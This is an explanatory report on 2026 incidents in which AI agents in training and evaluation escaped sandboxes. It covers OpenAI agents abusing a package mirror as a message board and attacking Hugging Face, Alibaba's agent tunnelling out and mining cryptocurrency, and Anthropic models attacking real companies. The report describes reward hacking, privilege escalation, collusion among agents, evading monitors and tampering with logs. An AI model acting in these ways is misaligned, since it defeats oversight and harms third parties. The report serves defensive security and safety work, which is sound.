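The six agencies hold that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, and that organisations should secure them within their existing frameworks. The NIST post likewise describes shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access as the same problems that identity specialists have dealt with for decades. All four of NVIDIA's recurring failures existed long before agents, and Eykholt and colleagues describe many agent vulnerabilities as familiar weaknesses. Extending existing frameworks is also practical, because companies already own the tools and employ people who understand them.

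By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum writes that agents bring challenges that existing frameworks "were not designed to address". The usual login and permission standards rely on software behaving predictably and acting as one identifiable party. An agent may take a different route to its goal each time and pass parts of the job to other agents. One commenter on NIST's post pointed out that the work as a whole can drift from what the user authorised even when every identity is known and every permission is valid. Another objected that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access. Several commenters were promoting their own products, but the invoice agent shows that the objection is real.

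CaMeL, a design that the Forum describes, goes beyond ordinary access rules. It turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted language, then tracks where each piece of data came from as the program runs. If an address came from a stranger's email, a rule can stop the agent from sending private files to it, without relying on a model to recognise the attack. The design suits requests that the system can turn into a program in advance, but probably works less well for open-ended tasks like debugging.

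Most respondents to NIST's request for information took a position between the two. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents pose new threats and that established principles still apply but need adapting. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) takes a similar position on training and evaluation.

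The failures that testers have documented mostly support extending existing practice. Existing controls can stop an agent from answering strangers and keep keys out of its environment. The invoice example is harder, but the company can still use an old method, which is to let the agent pay approved invoices and send everything else to a person. This works if legitimate jobs rarely need an action that nobody listed. If they often do, the company needs either frequent approval prompts, which people handle badly, or a second model that judges whether an action belongs to the task and is sometimes wrong. How often this happens will vary between jobs, and none of the guides offers an estimate.

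## February to June 2026: training environments that taught agents to look for ways around

The access rules in the 2026 guidance apply to agents that companies have deployed. For companies that train agents, the problem started earlier, because training itself could make a model more likely to look for access it hadn't been given.

The Chinese technology company Alibaba reported an early case in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on an agent model called ROME. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about the servers training the model. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected an intruder or a configuration mistake, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

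In one episode, the agent opened a tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which can let someone connect back in despite limits on incoming traffic. The agent also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Its sandbox should have prevented the outside connections. The team first learned of the problem from the cloud firewall, not from its training measurements.

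Neither the tunnel nor the mining was requested in any task or needed to complete one. *Let It Flow* attributes the actions to reinforcement learning but doesn't show that they earned any reward. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent in training can misuse its host, but weak evidence about the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic later traced some of their own agents' behaviour to defects in training tasks.

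### How a broken task becomes a security problem

In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes, for example, an agent in training that had to publish a post on a social media site running locally. The post's "updated" time had to show an exact moment in April 2025, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser ran with root access, which allows a program to do almost anything on a machine. It used the browser's access to gain root access itself and changed the time directly, and the training system rewarded it.

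The task required something the interface couldn't do, and the sandbox gave the browser far more rights than it needed. The agent would probably have failed without root rights, and it would have had little reason to look for them if the time setting had worked.

A single success matters because of how training weights each attempt. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a system that trains agents with GRPO, a common method in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. In the standard version, each attempt's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the task with the post, and success earns 1 and failure 0.

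| Result of 16 attempts | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | None | 0 |
| One succeeds, by using root rights | +3.9 | −0.26 |
| Eight succeed | +1 | −1 |

If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the task, but if one succeeds by getting through a gap in the sandbox, the update pushes the model strongly towards what that attempt did and slightly away from the honest failures. Other training methods use different formulas, but any that favours higher-scoring attempts pushes the model in the same direction.

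Other tasks can be done honestly, but cheating is easier. Another of OpenAI's agents had to recreate a software library it couldn't see, using a tool that showed how the hidden original responded to test inputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored. It used the flaw to reach the original and copied it into its answer, which also earned a reward.

Most cheating at OpenAI is less dramatic. Agents find answers on public websites or in version history, the record of past changes to a project's code. *Agent Lightning v1.0* reports both among its own coding agents. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes another training system, cites an audit of 731 agent runs in which finding the accepted fix on the public web accounted for 57 per cent of the reward hacks, and searching the project's history for 9 per cent. OpenAI concedes that cheating is hard to distinguish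 from legitimate shortcuts in training, since people often want an agent to find shortcuts.

Looking up an answer is a security problem when the sandbox is supposed to be offline. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent, downloading data that shortened the task. In about 0.2 per cent, it increased its own access after being blocked, for example by reaching a command line from an interface that wasn't supposed to offer one. Prompts telling it not to do this didn't always stop it. At the same rates, a million episodes would include about 100 successful breaches of the network restrictions.

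### May 2026: notes on OpenAI's package server

Some of OpenAI's tasks needed files that the agent had no way to get. In one case the team had forgotten to upload the file, according to SC Media's report of a talk by OpenAI.

On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. It could contact the package mirror and little else, so it tried to make the mirror fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file on the mirror.

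Four days later, an agent in another training run lacked a file from a protein database. It worked out that another agent might have the file and left a note on the server asking for it. From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own, eventually forming what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents could write there without breaking in because the shared credentials OpenAI had given them, which its timeline calls "reader" credentials, also let them write files.

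OpenAI had intended to keep most agents in training and evaluation isolated from one another, but an agent could leave text on the shared server for the next one to read. If the server had not accepted files from sandboxes, agents could not have used it as a message board in this way.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. Agents in some other workloads already had limited web access through OpenAI's controlled cache, and misused it. On 13 May, an agent in one of these workloads used a stranger's publicly visible token to look for the missing protein file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 May, agents found six such tokens, used them to write to Hugging Face, and set up a relay there. Their first request through the relay was a web search for a file they wanted. OpenAI has no evidence that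 this was connected to the attack on Hugging Face in July.

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. Yet agents were still exchanging messages in June, by then on a second package server as well. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before and between its actions, had focused on coding agents used by staff rather than on research workloads such as training. According to OpenAI's later timeline, an agent wrote the first file on 20 April, 18 days before the spreadsheet task.

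### Did the habit grow during training?

After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from past training. In one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack, agents probed infrastructure outside their task more often as training went on. Cheating also rose over the runs behind that model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed at about the same rate, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that another agent wasn't supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the messages arose because training with an official collaboration tool had taught the model that working with other agents was worthwhile.

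The rise in probing is consistent with rewards strengthening the habit. But it comes from part of a single run, and the model was also becoming more capable, so it may have spotted more openings as well as looked for them more often. A second run with the defective tasks repaired would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI reports none. No one outside OpenAI has checked its account of May. METR (2026), a research organisation that independently reviewed the agents' behaviour in July, excluded the earlier training incidents.

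An outside experiment suggests that agents can behave this way without OpenAI's training. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, built a simplified copy of the spreadsheet task, with unreachable files and a package server that supposedly had internet access. They gave it to GLM 5.2, a publicly available model. In all 64 runs, the model tried to misuse the server to get online, and in 7 it left test files behind. It expressed reservations about hacking in only 2 runs, and went ahead both times, but in 47 runs it expressed concern that making up the missing data would be wrong.

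The copy had fewer tools and services than OpenAI's real environment, which may have drawn the model's attention to the server and raised the rate. It also contained a note explaining how the server worked. Getting agents to ask each other for help was much harder until the researchers added a line telling the model it had been trained to collaborate. The experiment shows that an impossible task and a reachable server can be enough to start the probing, but not where GLM 5.2 picked up the tendency, which might have been from defective tasks in its own training.

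### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped a training run and discarded three days of work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had probably learned this from environments whose prompts did include a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed training.

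By then Anthropic was checking all its environments automatically, before and during training. But in spring it was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each one the checks flagged, and problems came in faster than staff could fix or remove them.

Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought. This matters for security because monitors read the chain of thought for signs of trouble, and a model whose reward depends on what it writes there may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) says the code calculating rewards could see the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error affected computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments.

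The damage from the error is uncertain. In one test, a model has to carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When writing a long chain of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error somewhat affected the model's ability to keep secrets, but Mythos Preview was also more capable in general.

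The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that a separate, smaller exposure of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6, and argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding it. The criticism seems fair, since checking what the reward code could read would have caught both errors.

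In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It had traced the leak to several misconfigurations and, while doing so, found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. During the freeze, the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, and Anthropic rebuilt the underlying software. Rewards and environments now have to follow a common specification.

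During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix. Some allowed cheating, some were broken and some were misconfigured. Anthropic hasn't said how many were of each kind, so it's unclear how many could have taught a model to look for ways around a restriction. Each flagged environment went back into the mix only after it was repaired.

The new checks still missed problems. In some cases the automated monitor correctly flagged an environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false alarm and the environment stayed in training. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

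The monitor also misses some cheating. When Anthropic tested it in the spring on known kinds of reward hacking, it caught about 90 per cent. It was less reliable when a model did only the part of a task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of cheating that the monitor had reliably caught. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40 per cent of the hacks below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because a model in training gets no such feedback.

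### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on defective environments to find out how they would affect the model. Anthropic chose 80 real environments that models had cheated in during at least one earlier run, or that reviewers had found open to cheating.

Anthropic then placed the model in simulated scenarios based partly on that summer's security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on building bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader, and keep trying to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. The same model before this training and several public Claude models behaved less badly in the cybersecurity scenarios.

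In September Anthropic published rates for one scenario, a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The task was impossible to complete honestly, and notes from other agents explained how to cheat. The specially trained model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs (margin of error about 26 to 52 per cent), while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

This is the most direct evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to attacks on other systems, but the agent never broke into real software, because another language model made up the result of every tool call. Anthropic also kept the exploits simple because it wanted to measure willingness rather than skill. Models in its tests seem more willing to do harm when they conclude that their surroundings are simulated, as they were here.

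The experiment also used only environments that were open to cheating, 80 in all, whereas in April Anthropic had flagged a little over a tenth of the environments in its production mix, and not all of those for cheating. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm a few bad environments would do among many good ones. Comparing the model with its earlier self also can't separate the effect of cheating from that of extra training on similar tasks. Training another copy on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate these effects better.

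A score of zero in the simulation is only mildly reassuring, because one of the eight models, Claude Mythos 5, had broken into a real company's database during an earlier security test.

Anthropic found no single root cause when it investigated why Mythos 5 tended to explain away evidence that its surroundings were real, but it did find more broken tasks. In some exercises on mock websites, the intended solution was unavailable, and the model guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts' passwords or made up data. It reasoned that this was acceptable because the site was only a simulation.

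Such episodes made up about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training. In the relevant kinds of task, the rate fell from 0.65 per cent early in the run to 0.14 per cent late in the run, whereas probing had risen at OpenAI. The two companies measured different things, since Anthropic counted only cases in which the model used the simulation as an excuse. But Anthropic's result shows that including broken tasks in training doesn't always make bad behaviour more common. Whether it does may depend on how often the behaviour earns a reward, which neither company has published.

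### Certifying an environment

Operators can repair their tasks before settling the question of causes. A broken task wastes training time and leads agents to probe, whether or not the habit lasts. After its freeze, Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass a rebuilt review before being used in another training run. The company hasn't published the full list of checks, but the failures described above suggest what a certificate should cover.

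| Question | How to check | Fault it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent do the task as intended? | Run a known solution with the agent's own tools, files and rights | The file nobody uploaded; the time nobody could set |
| Can it earn the reward some other way? | Have a second model look for ways to pass without doing the work | The copied software library |
| Is the network closed where it should be? | Try forbidden connections from inside the sandbox | Sandboxes with internet access by mistake |
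| What can runs share? | Write to each shared service from one run and try to read it from another | The notes on OpenAI's package server |
| What can the reward code read? | Compare its inputs with the specification | Rewards based on the chain of thought |

The first check has to run under the agent's restrictions, which is easy to overlook. If an engineer tests the social media task from an administrator's account, the time changes and the task looks fine. Alibaba's process for building programming tasks includes a version of the first two checks. A reviewing agent runs a known solution to confirm that the task is solvable, and a separate model then looks for ways to pass the tests without meeting the real objective.

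A certificate can also go out of date if a website that the task depends on shuts down or someone changes the network rules. *Arctic-SWE* therefore tests the network each time a sandbox starts, and abandons the attempt if a forbidden address answers. The test tries only three addresses, all of which cloud servers use to collect credentials, so a sandbox could pass with much of the internet open. But it runs far more often than a yearly audit. *Arctic-SWE* also warns against relying on proxy settings inside the sandbox, because the model can switch them off.

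Change control means that a certificate applies to one exact version of the task, its tools, its scorer and its network rules. Repairs especially need a new check, because fixing one fault can introduce another. If OpenAI had repaired the spreadsheet task by giving the agent web access, the agent could have fetched the documents, but it might also have found the finished spreadsheet. Closing a loophole can also break a task. *Agent Lightning v1.0* stopped its agents from reading past fixes by disabling Git, the standard tool for version history, and hiding its folder. That is sensible for most bug-fixing tasks, but it would make any task that needs Git impossible.

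Operators also need a record of which environment versions each checkpoint trained on. Anthropic had to discard only three days of work in February because it noticed the problem early and had a suitable checkpoint. If operators find a fault months later, they can use the record to identify which models it may have affected.

Some useful tasks can't pass the first check because nobody has solved them yet, and at the scale of modern training some broken tasks will get through anyway. An operator can prepare a model for such tasks by deliberately making some training tasks impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had a few such environments when it trained Mythos 5, but left them out of the final version because it worried that they made the model lazy and staff found the version without them much more usable.

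Anthropic now calls that a mistake. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider set of environments that teach appropriate limits, including some with impossible tasks. On a ten-point scale of how far a model bends its reasoning to justify a preferred action, where lower is better, the new version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Another model graded both versions in simulated scenarios, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the impossible tasks from that of the other environments.

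## July 2026: OpenAI's agents leave their test environment and enter Hugging Face

In May, OpenAI's agents had mostly used the package server to look for missing files. By late June, some were working on ExploitGym, a test in which the task is to break into software. Each agent gets a target program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain hidden text called a flag. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block hacking.

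In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a review for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the July attack ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

### 26 June to 7 July: the first break-in and the restart

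On 26 June, agents found a previously unknown flaw in the package server that let them use the login shared by many runs to gain administrator rights. They created administrator accounts for themselves, and within three days they could run commands on the server.

On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a machine checks others for services it could connect to. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run didn't have to stop.

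The agents' traffic kept growing, and late on 4 July the server failed. While restoring it the next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created, along with the software the agents had installed. OpenAI took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. On 6 July, OpenAI started a fresh copy of the server without the shared login, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, which makes the server software. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

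The message board seems to have played little part in that decision. On-call staff had found it eight days before the outage investigation, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about it or see why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI therefore repaired the server without addressing the agents' tendency to attack it. Starting with an empty server also couldn't remove what the research model had learned during training, when an earlier message board and a route to the internet were available.

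### 8 to 13 July: through the package server to Hugging Face

An agent reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than two days after the new server came online. Agents also found a new way to leave messages on the server. Within three hours of the first post on what became the main message board, 53 agents had written nearly 1,200 messages.

On 9 July, agents broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. Modal says the agents didn't breach its own platform. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset, checked that the tokens allowed changes to the site, and posted them on the board.

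Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exposed credentials from one of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process the datasets users upload. Their software did not have enough safeguards against malicious contents. By late afternoon, agents were running commands on a worker. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several clusters. In all, they ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

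At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these agents' runs, but don't know which one. If so, it probably did so by chance, since OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The true number is probably higher, because Hugging Face could count only actions it recovered from its own logs and from the agents' base at Modal. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face says most of the actions failed. Daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 44 per cent of the actions on 11 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets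 that appeared to be connected with hacking tests, according to a passage that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

### 13 to 21 July: OpenAI recognises its own agents

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

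OpenAI's own systems were still at risk. On 13 July, agents had taken over the rebuilt package server and stolen the key it used to sign logins. On 19 July, agents in another run found the key where the earlier ones had left it and used it to make themselves administrators. A monitoring tool raised an alert that day, but much of the damage happened afterwards.

| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
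| 12:03 | The tool reports unusual account activity connected with the package server |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of the machine underneath the package server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

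On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had seen the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the point when OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the first production worker leaked its credentials.

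### How 700 agents joined one attack

The evaluations that resumed on 7 July launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the unsanctioned board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were already using the board before the attack and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined it.

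In their chains of thought, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help everyone on the board find a way to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. A few acted as coordinators and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own score but might produce information for the rest. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, such as asking for objections before a risky step, although one agent waited only about 40 seconds for replies before going ahead.

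#### The 198 unsolved tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These 198 made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700)).

Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that nobody can break into 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, through the intended flaw. If that is right, models must have passed some of those tasks in another way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag.

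Extra time may explain part of the pattern. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed more reasoning. An agent that solves its task can finish early, while one with an impossible task may spend days looking for another way, so the 93 per cent figure doesn't separate the effect of impossibility from that of extra time. Either way, OpenAI could have reduced the risk by leaving out the unsolved tasks or giving agents much less time on them. Leaving them out would lose useful information, because a stronger model might solve some, which would show how far it had advanced. Short runs under close supervision would keep most of that information.

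Accounts differ on why the agents entered Hugging Face. Hugging Face and OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read parts of the transcripts, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained by cheating. In fact, they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

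#### Cheating as a group habit

The board may have changed how agents behaved, or it may only have brought together agents that would have misbehaved anyway. We can't tell which from this incident, because most of the agents that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat.

The way the attack spread favours the first explanation, at least for the choice of target. Wijk and colleagues found that only about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face worker. After another agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds left other projects to join. Agents acting as recruiters pressed others, especially those near the end of their allowance, to risk their scores for the group.

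Stricter scoring probably wouldn't have been enough to stop this. The agents believed the scorer would reject a dishonest flag, so they looked for ways to trick it instead of giving up. Preventing them from reading each other's messages would probably have helped more. But the review covered only agents that used the board, so it can't show how the same agents would have behaved alone.

#### What the independent review could examine

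Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted API credits and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the quality of the safeguards, or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the reviewers say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions.

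There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so the reviewers had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The reviewers caught several of the model's errors, expect that they missed others, and can't rule out that it misled them. Some of the agents under review had tried to alter records of their own actions.

The figures for participation are fairly reliable. The reviewers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. The reviewers' descriptions of motives are less certain because they depend more on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries.

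The public evidence about the decision to continue on 27 June is OpenAI's own account. More evidence may emerge from legal inquiries. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

### Why the controls failed

#### Isolation

Each run had its own container, meant to separate the agent from the host and other agents. On 9 July, two agents independently gained root access to the virtual machine underneath their containers. But agents could communicate without breaking out of their containers, because all of them could use the same package server.

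Stronger sandboxes would have made the two breakouts harder, but they wouldn't have stopped the attack by themselves, because agents had already reached the internet on 8 July, the day before the breakouts. OpenAI also needed to prevent one run from reading what another had left on a shared service, for example by giving each run its own copy of the packages.

#### Network denial

OpenAI blocked these runs from connecting directly to the internet. The block stopped one of the agents with root access when it tried to connect on 9 July, but the agent then got out through the package server.

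The firewall allowed traffic to the package server, although the server could forward requests to other sites. A second firewall that let the server reach only the software sources it needed would have blocked most of the sites the agents used, including the application at Modal. It would have been less effective against sites on the permitted list.

#### Shared credentials

The shared login was meant only for installing packages, but in June, as in May, it also let agents write to the server. One flaw then let agents use this ordinary login to control the whole server.

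OpenAI removed the shared login during the rebuild, but according to Willison's timeline, agents built their next message board through a part of the server that required no login. Separate read-only logins, with anonymous access switched off, would have made the board harder to create and shown which run made each request. These changes might not have stopped every message, because a shared cache can still reveal what other users have requested.

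Credentials also let the agents do more damage at Hugging Face. Agents that took over the company's dataset-processing workers found keys to its cloud accounts, private network, code and internal messaging. If those workers had held only the access they needed to process datasets, the agents would have found it much harder to go further.

#### Package mirror

The mirror was meant to give OpenAI one outside connection to control instead of many, which also made it a single point of failure. Agents found at least four previously unknown flaws in it between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI fixed the first promptly, but agents were back on the internet within two days.

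A mirror without a live internet connection would have been much safer. Installing packages before the agent starts, as the cloud version of Codex does, should suit an evaluation well, because the operator knows the tasks in advance. An agent that needed an unexpected package would have to work without it, which might lower some scores. OpenAI later removed the package server from this environment.

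#### Alerting

On 27 June, the monitoring tool caught the port sweep and gave responders enough information to find the cause. OpenAI began its next security investigation because the server had crashed. It reports no alert after the restart that led it to the new activity until 19 July, by which time agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

The June investigation had shown what to look for. An alert for new messages on the server or unusual outgoing connections from it could have revealed the second board within hours. The agents also described their plans openly in their chains of thought, which OpenAI still wasn't routinely monitoring in research workloads. Preliminary tests after the incident indicated that Codex's auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

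#### Authority to stop

On-call staff are supposed to be able to contain a problem before senior managers have studied it. In June, they understood what the agents were doing but judged that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI hasn't explained why. A port sweep may have looked like normal activity in a hacking test.

A rule set in advance would have left less to the responders' judgement. For example, OpenAI could have required them to stop any run that probed machines outside its task, and required a senior manager to review the full record before anyone restarted it. Such a rule would sometimes interrupt harmless runs, but that would usually just waste some computing time and delay a result.

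Stopping the June run wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from runs launched after 7 July. The decision to restart probably mattered more, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of its package server, and it still let new agents use the rebuilt one.

### An old failure, at a new speed

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that OpenAI made ordinary security mistakes by running hostile code in an environment that wasn't built for it and giving every agent access to a shared service with an internet connection. Web browser designers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually break out of a sandbox, so they add further barriers behind it.

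OpenAI's report puts more weight on what the agents could do. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and says companies can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

Horatau is largely right about how the agents got out. Most of the failed controls had weaknesses that security engineers would recognise, and OpenAI could have fixed several with existing technology. But bad design alone doesn't explain how agents found four new flaws in the package server in 17 days, or how hundreds of them switched to the same attack within hours. The agents' abilities made ordinary mistakes far more damaging. A human team might have found the same openings, but probably couldn't have tried so many at once.

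Horatau is probably wrong to say that OpenAI's clean-up after the first break-in left behind the material that agents used to regain control on 19 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents stole the signing key on 13 July, a week after the rebuild. OpenAI hadn't yet noticed that theft, so the failure was in detection rather than clean-up.

### Hugging Face's defence

Hugging Face found the attack with the help of a language model that sorts through its security records to separate real warnings from routine noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A combination of warnings revealed the break-in. The company then closed the two weaknesses in its dataset software, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with public models or datasets.

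Hugging Face didn't respond fast enough to keep the agents out of its internal systems. The last action it recovered came about 58 hours after the first worker leaked its credentials. The attack spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that alerts used to take longer to reach someone, at least at weekends.

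Investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly available model that they could run on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days, and that running the model locally kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

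Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. Wijk and colleagues had a similar experience, as OpenAI's filters obstructed them until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. Providers could arrange similar access for trusted security teams in advance, but a team that relied on this would still have to send sensitive evidence to another company.

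Running a model privately is still risky because the records it reads may contain working credentials and text written by the attacker, which could include a prompt injection. GLM-5.2 also tried to misuse a package server in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. An investigator should therefore remove any working credentials from a copy of the records, then give the model that copy in a sandbox with no network access.

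## July to September 2026: security tests that reached real organisations through an open connection

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute each confirmed that agents in their own security tests had attacked real organisations or people. The agents' machines already had an open connection to the internet, so they didn't have to break out, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed several previously unknown flaws to get out of their test environment.

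### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began checking its own tests. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and added a fourth incident on 9 September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an AI security company. As in ExploitGym, the agent had to break into a target to find a hidden flag, but here the scenario was fictional.

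Anthropic told the agents in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts also didn't list which systems the agents could attack, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, had switched off its hacking filters. Seven runs reached real systems. In each, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

The earliest run, in January 2026, used a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to give up, but Anthropic had misconfigured the harness and the command for this didn't work. The agent then found a stranger's server, gained administrator rights with a password stored there, and read one person's private information. It tried to give up seven more times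 before its token budget ran out.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name was nearly identical to that of Irregular's fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before it came across the real company's website. It downloaded user records, deleted a user's account and stopped when the site no longer responded.

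An unreleased research model lost its target machine when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's system. It treated the whole internet as a replica built for the exercise. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped the attack.

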